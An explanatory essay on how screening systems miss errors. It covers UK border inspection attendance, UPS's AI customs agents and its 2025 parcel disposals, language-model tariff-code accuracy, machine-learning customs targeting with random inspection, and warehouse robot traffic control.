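### Counting false releases at the warehouse door

The fires and the missing lorries are failures at different points, and the usual way of scoring a gate detects only one of them. Suppose that 1,000 bad consignments reach a border and the gate selects 900 for inspection. Measured at the decision, the false release rate is 10%. Suppose also that inspectors catch 80% of the bad consignments they open. The share that reaches the warehouse door then depends on who turns up:

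| Selected bad consignments that attend | False release rate at the decision | Bad consignments that reach the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 28% |
| 82% | 10% | 41% |
| 50% | 10% | 64% |
| None | 10% | 100% |

In general, if the gate selects a share s of the bad consignments, a share a of those attend, inspectors catch a share d of the ones they see, and follow-up catches a share r of the absentees in time, the share that gets through is

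1 − s[ad + (1 − a)r]

The table assumes that r is zero. If councils caught half of the lorries that never arrived before anyone used the goods, the 41% would fall to 33%, which is why the lack of outcome data from Defra matters. If both a and r are zero, every bad consignment gets through, however good the selection and inspections are.

The formula also shows that money is better spent on raising attendance than on improving selection. If half of the selected bad consignments attend inspection, improving selection from 90% to 95% would catch another 20 of the 1,000, while raising attendance from 50% to 60% would catch another 72.

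Nobody knows what share of the harmful consignments selected for inspection at Sevington never arrive, because the published 18% covers all selected consignments, most of which are harmless. Of the 14,000 consignments that Ashford inspected in early 2025, it held, rejected or destroyed 334, or about 2.4%. At that rate, 1,000 selected consignments would include about 24 with something wrong. If absence were random, the 180 missing consignments would include four or five of those. They would probably include no serious disease risk, since Dover District Council notes that most such problems are minor errors in documents.

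But absence is unlikely to be random, since a driver with something to hide has the most to gain from skipping the inspection. All 24 could be among the 180 without changing the attendance figures. To find out, Defra could send officers to meet a random sample of the missing lorries at their destinations and inspect the goods.

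## UPS and the AI agents that clear parcels through US customs

UPS, the American parcel carrier, had no trouble enforcing its holds in autumn 2025, because a parcel that hasn't cleared US customs stays in the carrier's building, whereas a lorry driver can ignore the turning for Sevington. But thousands of parcels sat in its buildings for weeks, and UPS disposed of some of them. By then the company was using AI agents for customs paperwork, and these had more to do than the timer and the risk engine at the British border.

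### What the paperwork requires

A customs entry is the declaration that an importer, or a broker acting for the importer, files to bring goods into a country. A US entry must describe the goods and give their value, country of origin and ten-digit tariff code. The first six digits come from the Harmonized System, which most of the world's customs authorities share, and the US adds the other four. Royal Mail's *Sending items to the USA* explains that origin means where an item was made, not where it was posted. Senders must give details of every item in a parcel, so a box from Leeds containing a Chinese toy, an Italian scarf and a jar of Yorkshire jam needs three codes and three origins.

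Until 29 August 2025, a parcel worth $800 or less could usually enter the US duty-free and with much less paperwork. This "de minimis" exemption dated from 1938. According to the German broadcaster DW, the number of parcels using it grew from 140 million in 2014 to 1.36 billion in 2024, or about 3.7 million a day. The Trump administration first ended the exemption for China and Hong Kong, then for all other countries. Many postal services weren't ready, and 88 suspended some or all parcel deliveries to the US. People who would normally have gone to the post office took their parcels to UPS and its competitors, often without the information customs now required.

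### What UPS says its agents do

UPS is also a customs broker that prepares and files entries for importers. Its chief executive, Carol Tomé, told investors in October 2025 that the company had added "agentic AI" to this work to cope with the new volume, according to AlphaStreet's *United Parcel Service, inc (UPS) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). *UPS Automates 90% of Daily Customs Clearances With AI Agents*, from the payments news site PYMNTS, describes software that classifies the goods, prepares the documents and checks for errors in one continuous process, with a person taking over the cases it cannot resolve. Neither account covers what triggers that handoff, or whether an agent can file an entry without anyone's permission.

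Choosing a tariff code takes more authority than approving or escalating a parcel. In the first section's example of the box from Shanghai, the machine at the gate could not change the sender's declaration, whereas UPS's software helps write it. If one model both picks the code and checks it, the error that led to a wrong code may also lead the model to approve it. Customs officers might still catch the mistake, but they inspect only a small share of what arrives.

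Tomé gave the figures in the first two rows below, and the other two follow from them.

| | March 2025 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Packages a day needing dutiable clearance | 13,000 | 112,000 |
| Share cleared without manual intervention | 21% | 90% |
| Packages a day cleared that way | 2,730 | 100,800 |
| Packages a day left for people | 10,270 | 11,200 |

Automation handled almost all of the growth. The total rose by 99,000 packages a day, but the number left for people rose by only 930. If the automated share had stayed at 21%, people would have had to deal with more than 88,000 a day.

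It is unclear how much of this the AI agents achieved. The PYMNTS headline attributes the whole 90% to them, but Tomé credited "technology" and mentioned agentic AI in a different part of the call. A package would also count as cleared without manual work if ordinary software reused the customs code from a shop's earlier shipments of the same T-shirt.

The packages had changed too, so the rise from 21% to 90% may reflect better software, easier parcels or both. If UPS's software still cleared only 21% of the kind of package it handled in March, it could have reached 90% overall by clearing 99% of the new ones, which is conceivable if most of those came from large online shops with good data.

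The cases left for people had probably become harder. Tomé said that the senders in the last 10% "really needed some help", and her colleague Kate Gutmann described repeated calls to private individuals, many of them posting food to relatives. As an invented example, if an average case took ten minutes in March and thirty in September, the daily work would have risen from about 1,700 hours to 5,600, although the number of cases hardly changed. Review capacity depends on hours, so a count of escalated cases can hide a severe shortage.

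In a June 2026 press release carried by Stockwatch (2026), UPS also reports that 97% of its shipments clear customs on the first day of entry. This figure measures speed, so it includes parcels that needed an employee's help but still cleared that day. It doesn't mean that automation rose from 90% to 97%.

### How often language models get the code right

UPS has not given an error rate with these figures, so they don't show how many entries were correct. When software clears a parcel with the wrong code, the importer pays the wrong duty, and probably nobody notices this false release. If 2% of the 100,800 automatic clearances a day were wrong, there would be about 2,000 false releases daily. By carefully auditing 3,000 random entries, about 3% of one day's automatic clearances, UPS could fairly cheaply measure an error rate near 2% to within about half a percentage point.

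Public tests suggest that the task is difficult. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification*, give the example of a stick-on plastic screen protector for phones. The correct code is 3919.90, because heading 39.19 specifically covers self-adhesive plastic film and the tariff's rules put a specific heading ahead of a general one. Language models often choose 3926.90, for "other articles of plastics", because the product is plastic. They tend to get one aspect of a product right, such as its material, and overlook a rule that gives priority to another.

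Their system, which several Shanghai customs officials helped to design, handles this by fixing the order of steps in advance. A language model first extracts the product's material, form and use. A search finds about forty possible headings, and the model cuts these to ten. It then reads the legal notes for those ten, which sometimes exclude a heading that seemed to fit perfectly, and keeps three. After choosing the six-digit code, it gives its three best answers with a confidence score and quotations from the rules. Because the model never chooses its own steps, the system has less freedom than most AI agents.

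The team tested it on 632 products from *HSCodeComp* (2025), a benchmark built from the listings of large online shopping platforms. Its first answer matched the official code for 75.0% of products at four digits and 64.2% at six. At least one of its three answers matched at six digits for 78.3% of products. The model was Qwen3.6-plus with its extended reasoning turned off, so a stronger model might do better.

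Some of the official answers were probably wrong. For the screen protector, the benchmark gives 3926.90. A second language model and then a human expert reviewed all 226 six-digit disagreements. They found the system's answer better supported in 96 cases and the benchmark's in 34, judged 83 open to reasonable disagreement, and attributed 13 to faulty data. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the true accuracy is about 85.8% if the 96 and the 13 count as correct, but adding those 109 cases to the 406 matches gives 515 out of 632, or 81.5%. Even 81.5% may be too high, because the review covered only disagreements and would have missed cases where the system and the benchmark made the same mistake.

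Older tests scored lower. In September 2025, Yuvraj and Devarakonda reported in *ATLAS* that a model they had trained on US customs rulings got 40% of ten-digit codes and 57.5% of six-digit codes right, 15 percentage points better than OpenAI's GPT-5-Thinking. On HSCodeComp, the best system in the original tests got 46.8% right at ten digits, compared with a reported 95% for experienced people. Those results are now out of date, and the *ATLAS* test used different products, so the numbers don't form a trend. But a US entry needs all ten digits, and Zhang and colleagues tested only the first six.

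A system with 64% accuracy could still be useful at a gate, because only the answers it approves have to be right. Suppose it is confident about 600 of 1,000 products and gets 594 of those right, but gets only 50 of the other 400 right. Its overall accuracy is 64.4%. If it approves the 600 and escalates the rest, only 1% of its approvals are wrong, but it escalates 40% of cases. To approve 90% of cases with the same 1% error rate, a system must be right at least 89% of the time overall.

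UPS's software may meet that standard. It may handle easier products than the benchmark's, and many shippers supply the code themselves. It may also make more errors than anyone has counted. To choose between these explanations, an outsider would need to know how accurate the software is on the cases it approves, which a benchmark's overall score doesn't measure.

One possible escalation rule is to run two models and send a person every case where they disagree. When Zhang and colleagues ran a smaller model through the same steps, it gave the same six-digit code as the larger one for 77.4% of the 632 products, so the rule would have escalated 143. Its usefulness depends on how often the agreed answers were right, and two related models may well make the same mistakes.

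### The backlog of autumn 2025

Importers typically have ten days after goods arrive to submit the documents and pay what they owe, according to the BBC's *US shipping chaos*. By early October many UPS customers had waited far longer. Nicole Lobo, a student who had moved home to Philadelphia, was still waiting for ten boxes after six weeks. Janani Mohan, an engineer in Michigan, saw a tracking alert that UPS would dispose of a box containing her wedding dress and her grandmother's sari. An Oregon tea company had five shipments stuck, worth more than $100,000 in total. The exporter Swedish Candy Land had more than 700 packages held up and paid roughly $50,000 in refunds.

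Tracking messages made things worse. UPS told one customer that it had disposed of a shipment, then that the shipment was on its way, according to the freight news site The Loadstar. Another customer read that a package had been "destroyed" under customs guidelines and that the sender could provide more information. The customs broker GHY warned clients in *UPS Disposes of U.S.-Bound Packages Over Customs Paperwork Issues* (2025) that the notices were often too vague for anyone to fix the problem in time.

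UPS said it cleared more than 90% of parcels on the first day, but did not say how many it was holding. A high first-day rate can still leave a large backlog. If 10% of 112,000 packages a day missed the first day and then waited an average of one week, about 78,000 would be in storage at any time.

UPS blamed missing or incomplete information from shippers. A spokeswoman said in Fox Business' *UPS may begin disposing of imported packages over customs issues* that the company had made "more than three contacts per package" to get it. But seven people told the BBC that they had heard nothing about a problem before the disposal alert. Both accounts could be true in some cases. US buyers became the legal importer for many of these parcels, while UPS spoke of contacting shippers, so a message may have reached the sender but not the buyer. This can't be the whole explanation, because several of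 the seven were businesses that had shipped the goods themselves. UPS may also have sent repeated messages to a wrong address.

Missing data clearly caused much of the problem, since private senders suddenly had to know tariff codes for goods such as biscuits, but several accounts suggest it wasn't the only cause. Some shippers told The Loadstar that their paperwork was complete. Lobo promptly answered a request for more details in early September, then heard nothing until the disposal notice later that month. Her tracking page began updating again after the BBC asked about the parcel. After another BBC enquiry, UPS asked Mohan for a few more documents, and her parcel then appeared to clear. Both parcels seem to have been stuck because nobody was working on them.

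Swedish Candy Land switched to FedEx and its parcels began to arrive, only a few days slower than before the change. The sweets and the sender were the same, which suggests that the carrier made the difference. But the company switched after the worst weeks, and it may also have improved its paperwork.

No published account shows that the AI agents caused any of these losses. The agents may have correctly escalated parcels with missing data to people who were too busy to deal with them. They may also have rejected good paperwork or misread a customer's reply. Outsiders can't tell without a record, for each lost parcel, of what was missing, whom UPS contacted and who or what approved the disposal. Cynthia Allen Schenk, a supply chain veteran whom The Loadstar quotes, blamed abrupt rule changes and poor communication between carriers, brokers and customers, and did not mention AI.

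### Destroying a parcel

The three big express carriers respond differently when a customer does not reply, according to the trade publication Supply Chain Dive. UPS returns an uncleared parcel at the shipper's expense, but if the customer does not respond, it considers the parcel abandoned and disposes of it. FedEx lets the shipper choose between return and disposal. DHL Express tries for ten days to get the missing information, then sends the parcel back so that it leaves the country before day 15, when the usual period for clearing standard freight ends. All three were working under the same customs rules, so disposing of parcels when customers did not respond was partly UPS's choice.

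If customs later find a wrong code on an approved parcel, they can bill the importer for the difference, and a delayed parcel can still arrive. But a wrongful disposal is permanent, and no one can open the box afterwards to check whether the declaration was accurate. An agent with approve-or-escalate authority should therefore not be able to destroy anything, and escalating a case should not start a timer that ends in disposal.

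The possibility of destruction also affects how the rest of the gate should work. In the first section's threshold example, each wrongly stopped consignment cost £200. If it is instead incinerated at a loss of £5,000, the threshold rises from about 0.37% to about 3.3%. The gate should then let through goods almost nine times as risky, because review itself can now harm honest customers. Keeping holds reversible is a much better solution than accepting that extra risk.

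Carriers have a financial reason to dispose of parcels too soon. Suppose storage costs $1 a day and there is a 2% chance each day that the missing information arrives. Waiting another day is worthwhile for any parcel worth more than $50 to its owner. But because the carrier pays for storage and doesn't bear the owner's loss, it will stop waiting too early if it considers only its own costs. The declared value is not a good measure of what a parcel is worth to its owner, since a grandmother's sari may have a low declared value.

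Carriers do have to dispose of some goods. Fresh food won't survive a month in a warehouse, and a carrier can't return everything if the sender refuses to pay. For other goods, a carrier could require an employee to confirm before each disposal that the owner had received a warning and that no reply was waiting unread. That check should have found Lobo's answer. UPS says that its disposals comply with US customs regulations. Schenk wrote that the rules allow destruction only through "specific, supervised processes", and The Loadstar reported that UPS had released no details of its own processes.

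### The broker's responsibility

Under US law, only licensed brokers may conduct customs business on behalf of others. The US Code requires a broker to exercise "responsible supervision and control" over that business. Federal regulations list factors officials may consider when judging this, including how the broker trains its employees, how often customs rejects its entries, and how often a licensed individual audits the work. The rules describe the supervision of employees, but a broker that gives the work to software is still responsible for the entries. Rejection rates and audits work as well for software as for clerks, but training would need an equivalent, such as testing each new version before use.

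A licensed broker can't read every entry at this scale. At one minute each, 100,800 entries would take 1,680 hours, or 210 people each working an eight-hour day. The broker could instead audit random samples, track the rejection rate for each type of product, and withdraw the software's authority over any type it handles badly. The named "responsible person" at a European medicines wholesaler is in a similar position but answers for far fewer decisions.

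The importer of record, the party that customs holds liable for the duty, shares responsibility with the broker and must take reasonable care that the entry is accurate. Carriers often take on this role, but for many parcels since August 2025 the buyer has had it. Someone who orders a lamp from Denmark may therefore owe more duty because of a code that a carrier's software assigned.

The 2026 lawsuits against UPS concern tariff charges. On 20 February, Hali Anastopoulo sued the company in a federal court in Georgia for collecting tariffs that the Supreme Court had declared illegal, according to Top Class Actions (2026). Law360's *UPS Waiting On Feds To Refund Tariff Costs, Court Told* reports that in October UPS asked an Atlanta federal court to pause a proposed class action over such charges because it was itself waiting for government refunds. There appears to be no comparable suit or official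 finding about destroyed parcels. Senator Ron Wyden wrote to the Commerce Department to ask about the exemption's abrupt end, including whether officials had consulted the customs agency and the Postal Service beforehand (Wyden, 2025).

### Agents at other logistics companies

Other companies are giving agents different work. In October 2026 the freight broker C.H. Robinson introduced agents that cut the time to quote international freight from days to minutes, according to The STAT Trade Times' *C.H. Robinson launches AI agents to reduce global freight delays* (2026). A bad quote can lose the company money but doesn't destroy a customer's goods. According to S&P Global (2025), WiseTech, whose software many freight forwarders use, was building agents for customs, tracking and accounting work in 2025, and the shipping line Maersk launched an AI customs tool in June of that year.

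Amazon has moved the customs work to an earlier stage. Its PreDepart service uses generative AI to recommend a tariff code, then calculates and collects the duty before the goods leave, according to Amazon's cloud business AWS. This is the company's own description and includes no error rate. The timing is still sensible, because if a clerk refuses a parcel when the sender can't say where the teapot inside was made, the sender can take it home. UPS has also changed its shipping systems to collect more data from senders.

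## How customs services choose what to inspect, and what they fail to learn

Customs officers usually discover a wrong tariff code or a false value only if they inspect the goods, whether a clerk or an AI agent prepared the entry. *GraphFC* (Singh, Tsai and colleagues, 2023) gives figures for 90 countries, about 40% of which physically inspect less than 5% of shipments.

Some customs services use machine learning to help choose which shipments to open. The models, which are not AI agents, score declarations, and officers make the final choice. Shipments that nobody selects go through, so a low score usually amounts to approval.

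### From declaration to inspection list

A targeting model learns from past declarations for goods that officers inspected. It finds patterns that link fraud to details such as the importer, tariff code, country of origin and price per kilogram. For each new declaration, it predicts the chance of fraud and the extra duty an inspection would bring in. Officers then inspect the goods that rank highest, often the top few percent.

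The two predictions can rank consignments differently. A consignment with a 40% chance of fraud and $100 of duty at stake is worth $40 on average to inspect, while one with a 5% chance and $2,000 at stake is worth $100. The first ranks higher by chance of fraud but lower by expected revenue. Neither ranking accounts for harm that involves no unpaid duty, such as diseased meat.

Brazil has used a system called SISAM since August 2014. *Brazil's new integrated risk management solutions* (Coutinho and Jambeiro Filho, 2018), written by two officials who worked on the country's customs software, explains how SISAM scores each item in a declaration. The system estimates the probability of about 30 kinds of error, including false descriptions and missing import licences. For every detail that could be wrong, it also estimates how likely each alternative is and what taxes and permits that alternative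 would require. From these estimates it calculates the expected return of every possible inspection. It gives its reasons in ordinary language, and an officer decides whether to follow the suggestion. In 2018, about 30% of officers' decisions to check a declaration relied on SISAM.

Jambeiro Filho, Coutinho and Morgero (2024) report in *How Brazil transformed Customs control through artificial intelligence and other technologies* that by 2024 SISAM had been analysing all Brazilian import declarations for ten years. They write that people review all decisions made by the AI systems. This can't mean that officers check everything SISAM scores as low risk, because the article also describes declarations that clear without inspection.

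The World Customs Organization (WCO), an intergovernmental body, took its own model, DATE, as far as a pilot. WCO developed DATE with academic researchers and the Nigeria Customs Service, and began testing it on live import data in March 2020. WCO said at the launch that it planned to compare results from Tin Can Island port in Lagos, where the algorithms analysed the imports, with those from Onne port, which kept traditional methods. WCO's *An analytic model for fraud detection and advanced online course* (2022) describes a later, simpler version called LITE DATE, released with its source code and a training course. Publishing the code does not show that any country relies on the model. The studies of DATE's successors discussed below used past data, not live inspections.

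### Goods that nobody opens

A targeting model that learns only from the goods it selects for inspection can stay wrong indefinitely about the goods it approves. The same is true of the question-answering systems in the first section that learn only from the cases they refer to experts.

Suppose a new trade route carries 10,000 consignments a year. One in ten is fraudulent, but the model predicts a rate of 1% because the goods resemble legitimate trade from elsewhere. Officers have time to open only goods with a predicted risk above 5%, so they open none from this route. All 1,000 fraudulent consignments pass, and the next year's training data contains no evidence that the prediction was wrong.

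The way a model represents importers can make this worse. In *Active Learning for Human-in-the-Loop Customs Inspection*, Kim, Mai and colleagues (2020) flagged importers as high-risk if their past fraud rates were above the 90th percentile. An importer that officers have never inspected has no recorded frauds, so on this measure it looks the same as one that has passed a hundred inspections.

SISAM uses uninspected declarations to learn which goods, suppliers and descriptions normally go together, so it could come to treat an importer's repeated error as normal. To reduce this risk, it leaves out an importer's own uninspected declarations when it assesses that importer. It still uses those of other importers, so if a whole industry misdeclares a product in the same way, the error may well look normal.

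SISAM also used to lack evidence that officials already had. It learned from errors that officers found during clearance, because the importer then corrected the declaration. Errors found after the goods had left were false releases, the cases most needed for its training, but the declarations stayed unchanged and SISAM could not learn from them. Brazil has since connected SISAM to the systems that record these later discoveries, as Jambeiro Filho and colleagues report.

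Officers' own choices also help the model learn. About 70% of decisions to check goods in 2018 did not rely on SISAM, so it received results for goods it might never have selected. But experienced officers may overlook the same new route as the model, and the goods they choose are not a representative sample of those the model approves.

### Opening a random sample

Customs could expose the mistake on the new route by opening a random 1% of its consignments. In 100 inspections, officers would expect to find about 10 frauds. The standard error, which measures how far such an estimate typically strays by chance, is

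√(0.10 × 0.90 / 100) = 0.03

or 3 percentage points. The estimate of 10% is rough, but it is three standard errors away from the model's 1%.

The service could set an alarm to go off when a sample of 100 contains five or more frauds. The alarm would go off in about 1 in 300 samples if the true fraud rate were 1%, and in about 98% of samples if it were 10%.

Estimating the fraud rate takes longer on a small route. If a route carries 200 consignments a month and 10% are fraudulent, a 1% random sample means two inspections a month, and officers would wait five months on average to find the first fraud. They could inspect a larger share of the goods on new or small routes until they had enough results. The estimate will also be too low if inspectors miss frauds in the consignments they open. If they recognize only 80% of them, a true rate of 10% will appear as 8%.

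Random inspection thus measures false releases and also gives the model examples that it would never have selected. Researchers call this second use exploration, and they call inspecting the most suspicious goods exploitation. Customs services have to divide a fixed number of inspections between the two. Online shops face the same choice, which *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) lists among the field's research topics.

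### How much exploration pays

Kim and colleagues could test different divisions because three African countries had inspected nearly all their imports, so the researchers knew which consignments were fraudulent, including those a model would have approved. They replayed several years of records week by week and let the model learn only from the goods it selected. After a short transition, it could select 10% of imports.

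They compared letting DATE choose every inspection with letting it choose nine-tenths and choosing the remaining tenth, or 1% of all imports, at random. The last two columns show the extra duty collected as a share of the maximum possible with the same number of inspections.

| Data | Imports | Fraud rate | Targeting only | 90% targeted, 10% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country M | 0.42 million | 1.64% | 59.6% | 61.5% |
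| Country N | 1.93 million | 4.12% | 83.2% | 84.0% |
| Country T | 4.17 million | 8.16% | 15.6% | 56.7% |
| Artificial data | 0.1 million | 7.6% | 30.3% | 29.1% |

The differences in M and N were small. On the artificial data, which cover only a year, random inspection lost a little revenue. But the mix made a large difference in country T, where trade was changing quickly. For example, two countries supplied most of one category of goods in 2015, but by 2017 a third country had taken over.

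In Country T, targeting alone selected 410,949 items from just 1,392 importers. More than 255,000 of these were items that the mixed system did not select. Only 5.9% of that group were fraudulent, below the national average of 8.16%, so selecting the same number of items at random would have found more fraud. The mixed system selected as many items overall as targeting alone but found more than twice as many frauds.

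One importer's history explains part of the gain. Between January 2015 and August 2017, it brought in 59 shipments, eight of them fraudulent, and the simulated system inspected none of them. Then an exploratory inspection found a fraud worth $71 in extra tax. The updated model then selected later shipments, including one in April 2018 that yielded $2,387. Kim and colleagues found that the mixed system inspected 1,652 importers with a similar pattern of scattered frauds, and that targeting alone reached only 74 of them.

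The same results show how well random inspection measures missed fraud. The published counts and the overall fraud rate imply that about 6.0% of the goods that the mixed system's targeting passed over were fraudulent. Its exploratory inspections found a rate of 5.8%, so the service would have had a good estimate of its false releases without opening everything. That estimate would have been sobering, because about two-thirds of all frauds still got through.

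More elaborate exploration, which selected varied goods that the model was uncertain about, raised the revenue share in country T only from 56.7% to 57.7% at best. A model may learn more from these goods than from random ones, but they are not a representative sample, so their fraud rate doesn't measure false releases. A service that wants to know its error rate should choose at least some inspections at random.

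A follow-up study found that exploration can also make results worse. *Customs Fraud Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift* (Mai, Hoang and colleagues, 2021) used a simpler model on four countries and varied the share of inspections chosen at random from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%. The best share was 10% in country T, 20% in a country the paper calls C, and zero in M and N.

Nobody knows the best share in advance, so Mai and colleagues built a method called ADAPT to adjust it. ADAPT measures how much the new declarations differ from those of the previous four weeks, then picks a share near that level that has worked well before. In the last six months of data, ADAPT raised the revenue share from 10.9% to 56.5% in country T and from 28.8% to 36.6% in C, compared with targeting alone. But the revenue share fell from 96.6% to 88.6% in M and from 77.6% to 75.0% in N.

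The two studies appear to disagree about country M, where random inspection helped slightly in the first and hurt in the second. Much of the difference is probably due to how many imports officers could inspect. In the first study, they could open 10% of imports when only 1.64% were fraudulent, so they had many inspections to spare. In the second, they could open only 2%, so almost every random inspection replaced one of a likely fraud. ADAPT may also have devoted a larger share of inspections to exploration than the first study, which fixed that share at a tenth.

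The loss in M resembles an insurance premium. A service with stable trade pays it every year and gets little back, but it can't know that trade is still stable unless it keeps checking. In country T, a service that didn't keep checking would have ended up collecting about a fifth of the revenue that ADAPT did.

### Too few results, or the wrong ones

A model can also perform badly simply because it has few inspection results to learn from. *GraphFC* addresses this problem with a model that links declarations sharing an importer or a tariff code, which lets it learn from uninspected goods too. To imitate a low inspection rate, Singh and colleagues kept the results for a random 5% of past declarations in each of three countries and hid the rest.

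In country B, 93.7% of the 1% of imports that DATE ranked most suspicious were fraudulent when it was trained on every inspection result, but only 15.2% were when it was trained on 5% of the results. GraphFC reached 40.1% with the same 5%. GraphFC's lead over DATE was smaller in country C (86.9% against 80.3%), and the two models tied at 4.5% in country A. For importers absent from the training data, GraphFC did much better than DATE in country B (53.9% against 6.6%) but worse in country A (4.9% against 6.6%).

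These tests provide little evidence about a model that chooses its own inspections. The 5% was a random sample, so it represented all imports fairly. A customs service that opens only suspicious goods has few results, and those results overrepresent suspicious goods. *GraphFC* did not test a mix of targeted and random inspection, and its results would probably apply best to a service that already inspects at random.

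More inspections of the wrong kind may never correct a model. Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, studied this for insurance claims. They call a selection strategy consistent if the model's estimates settle on the true values as results accumulate. In their simulation, each claim had two warning signs, scored from 0 to 1, and the chance of fraud was

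1 / (1 + e^(−(ax + by)))

where x and y are the scores and a and b are weights that the insurer had to learn. Both true weights were 1. The insurer started with a guess of 2 and 1, then investigated 1,000 claims, and the researchers repeated this 50 times.

When the insurer always picked the most suspicious claim, it picked only claims with both signs at their maximum. It could learn only the sum of the two weights from these claims. Weights of 1.5 and 0.5 fit them as well as the true weights do, since both pairs predict an 88% chance of fraud. But the wrong pair predicts 82% for a claim with only the first sign and 62% for one with only the second, when the true chance is 73% for both. The insurer's estimates settled on wrong values, and more claims of the same kind would not have corrected them.

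The alternative was to pick claims at random, with each claim's chance of selection proportional to its predicted risk. In the simulations, the estimates then settled on the true weights. Revelas and colleagues offer a conjecture about when a strategy is consistent in this way, but leave the proof to future work.

Their proportional rule could cause officers to miss many frauds at a border, where most goods are legitimate. Suppose 100 of 10,000 consignments have a 50% risk of fraud, the rest have a 1% risk, and officers can open 100. If they opened only the high-risk consignments, they would find about 50 frauds. Under the proportional rule, about 70 inspections would go to low-risk consignments because there are so many of them, and officers would find about 16 frauds. Reserving a small fixed share of inspections for random selection, as Kim and colleagues did, sacrifices far fewer detections.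 With ten random inspections out of 100, officers would still find about 45 frauds.

### The burden on honest traders

Most traders selected at random have done nothing wrong. On the new route, 90 of the 100 inspections would be of compliant consignments. If each of those inspections cost the trader £200 in fees and delay, the total would be £18,000, or £2 for every compliant consignment on the route. That average is small, but an inspection is hard on a small firm if it makes the firm's only shipment of the month arrive late.

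Targeting also burdens honest traders, and it concentrates the burden on a few importers. In the country T simulation, targeting alone sent every inspection to about 1% of importers, who averaged 295 inspections each, and about 88% of those inspections found no fraud. Random selection at least gives every consignment the same chance of being inspected. Customs could also waive the fee when a randomly selected consignment is clean. Where the only risk is unpaid duty, officers could avoid delaying the goods by inspecting them at the importer's warehouse after delivery.

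A mathematical argument also supports giving everyone some chance of inspection. *Information Weighted Sampling for Detecting Rare Items in Finite Populations* (Hoogstrate and Klaassen, 2013) considers a search for one guilty item among many. If inspectors cannot work down a ranked list and may open the same item twice, the average number of inspections needed is the sum of p/q over all items, where p is the chance that an item is the guilty one and q is its chance of being picked at each inspection. The sum is smallest when q is proportional to the square root of p, so an item that is 100 times as risky should be inspected only ten times as often.

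Suppose ten containers out of 100 carry half of the total risk. Picking containers with equal probability takes 100 inspections on average. Picking them in proportion to risk also takes 100, because inspectors keep returning to the same suspicious but innocent containers. The square-root rule takes 80.

This rule suits a checkpoint where lorries or passengers arrive in an unpredictable order better than a customs office with a complete list of declarations. Hoogstrate and Klaassen find that when inspectors can rank the items, they do best to start with the riskiest and work down. This finding also assumes that the risk estimates are exactly right. If the estimates are wrong, as on the new route, there is more reason to inspect goods rated low-risk, because the ranking may have put the container with the violation near the bottom.

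### Fraudsters who adapt

An importer can learn which shipments a model fails to flag by sending low-value ones and noting which ones officers open. Similarly, some importers misdeclared goods at the UK border because they found that a low-risk label got them cleared. Kim and colleagues expect some fraudsters to reverse-engineer a model like this and give that as a reason to add random inspections, which nobody can learn to avoid if the draw is properly random.

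Inspecting a random 1% of lorries is still a weak deterrent, because an importer who sends 50 falsely declared lorries will probably have none of them picked. If a fine were the only penalty, it would have to exceed 99 times the profit from each fraud to make cheating unprofitable. Random inspection deters fraud mainly when one discovery leads to many targeted inspections, as it did for the importer with 59 shipments. An importer can avoid those inspections by starting again under a new company name, unless the customs service links companies by their owners, addresses or suppliers.

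Kim and colleagues also designed a safeguard that switches exploration to purely random selection when the model's recent predictions become unreliable, since this could indicate an attack. Their experiments can't measure how well the safeguard would deter fraud. The fraudsters in the data faced inspection of nearly every shipment and knew nothing of the simulated model, so they couldn't react to it. If a country really cut inspections to 10% of shipments, fraud would probably rise and might move to goods that the model rarely selects.

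Brazil limits what importers can learn from its software. A public tool called CLASSIF suggests tariff codes using SISAM's knowledge, but it uses only the description of the goods. An importer who keeps rewording a description until the tool suggests a cheaper code may still fail SISAM's full assessment, which is also based on the supplier and past errors. This secrecy slows fraudsters down, but it doesn't help customs learn which frauds it is missing.

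### What a low error rate among approved goods can prove

A low recorded error rate may only mean that few approvals were checked. Suppose a service approves a million consignments, 6% of them fraudulent, and later checks a random 1,000. Those contain about 60 frauds, of which officers recognize 48. If the service divides those 48 by all million approvals, its recorded error rate is 0.005%. Dividing by the 1,000 checks instead gives 4.8%, and adding the frauds that officers missed gives the true rate of 6%.

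Even the second figure can mislead if the later checks are not random. Checks that follow tip-offs will make approved goods look worse than they are, while checks on large firms with good records will make them look better. Similarly, a lack of complaints about a parcel broker's automated entries is weak evidence of how many tariff codes are wrong.

A low fraud rate in a random sample does limit how high the true rate is likely to be. If officers open 300 randomly chosen approved consignments and find no fraud, the service can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%, assuming officers recognize every fraud they open. If they recognize only 80%, the limit rises to 1.25%. Finding no fraud in 100 inspections is compatible with a true rate of almost 3%, even if officers recognize every fraud.

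The limit applies to the average, which can hide a bad route. If the 10,000 consignments from the new route have 10% fraud and 990,000 others have 0.5%, the overall rate is about 0.6%, and few officials would notice the difference from 0.5%. To find the problem, they would have to sample new routes and importers separately, and keep doing so, because fraudsters may change their methods immediately after the latest results.

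Random inspection cannot give enough assurance about rare and terrible cases. In the first section, the threshold for escalating cargo that could cause a £10 million loss was a one in 400,000 chance of that loss. Showing that the risk in approved cargo is below that threshold would take about 1.2 million random inspections that found nothing. Officials could instead send dummy devices through the system and count how many the model selects and the officers find. This test can measure detection with a few hundred parcels, but only for the kinds of device the testers thought to build.

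## Warehouse robots, permission to move and permission to restart

In a robotic warehouse, software approves many small movements every minute, and whether each is safe depends on where all the other robots are. A customs officer, by contrast, can usually judge each consignment on its own.

The software is a traffic controller, a scheduling program that typically divides the floor into cells or larger zones. Before entering a cell, a robot requests it from the controller. If the cell is free, the controller reserves it for the robot. Once the robot reports that it has arrived, the controller frees the cell it left. If another robot holds the requested cell, or if no answer comes, the robot waits. Wrongly granting a cell puts two robots in the same place, while wrongly refusing one leaves a robot idle beside an empty cell.

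People don't reserve cells, so the controller can't detect a worker who steps onto the floor to pick up a dropped box. A separate safety system, such as a laser scanner on the robot or a light beam across a gateway, has to detect the worker and stop movement without needing approval. In a fenced area, a person then normally has to authorise the restart, because an unbroken beam shows only that the gateway is clear. The worker may still be crouching behind a rack. The restart button should therefore be outside the fence, where whoever presses it can see the whole area.

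The controller and the safety system both follow fixed rules and are not AI agents, although some robots now use AI to navigate.

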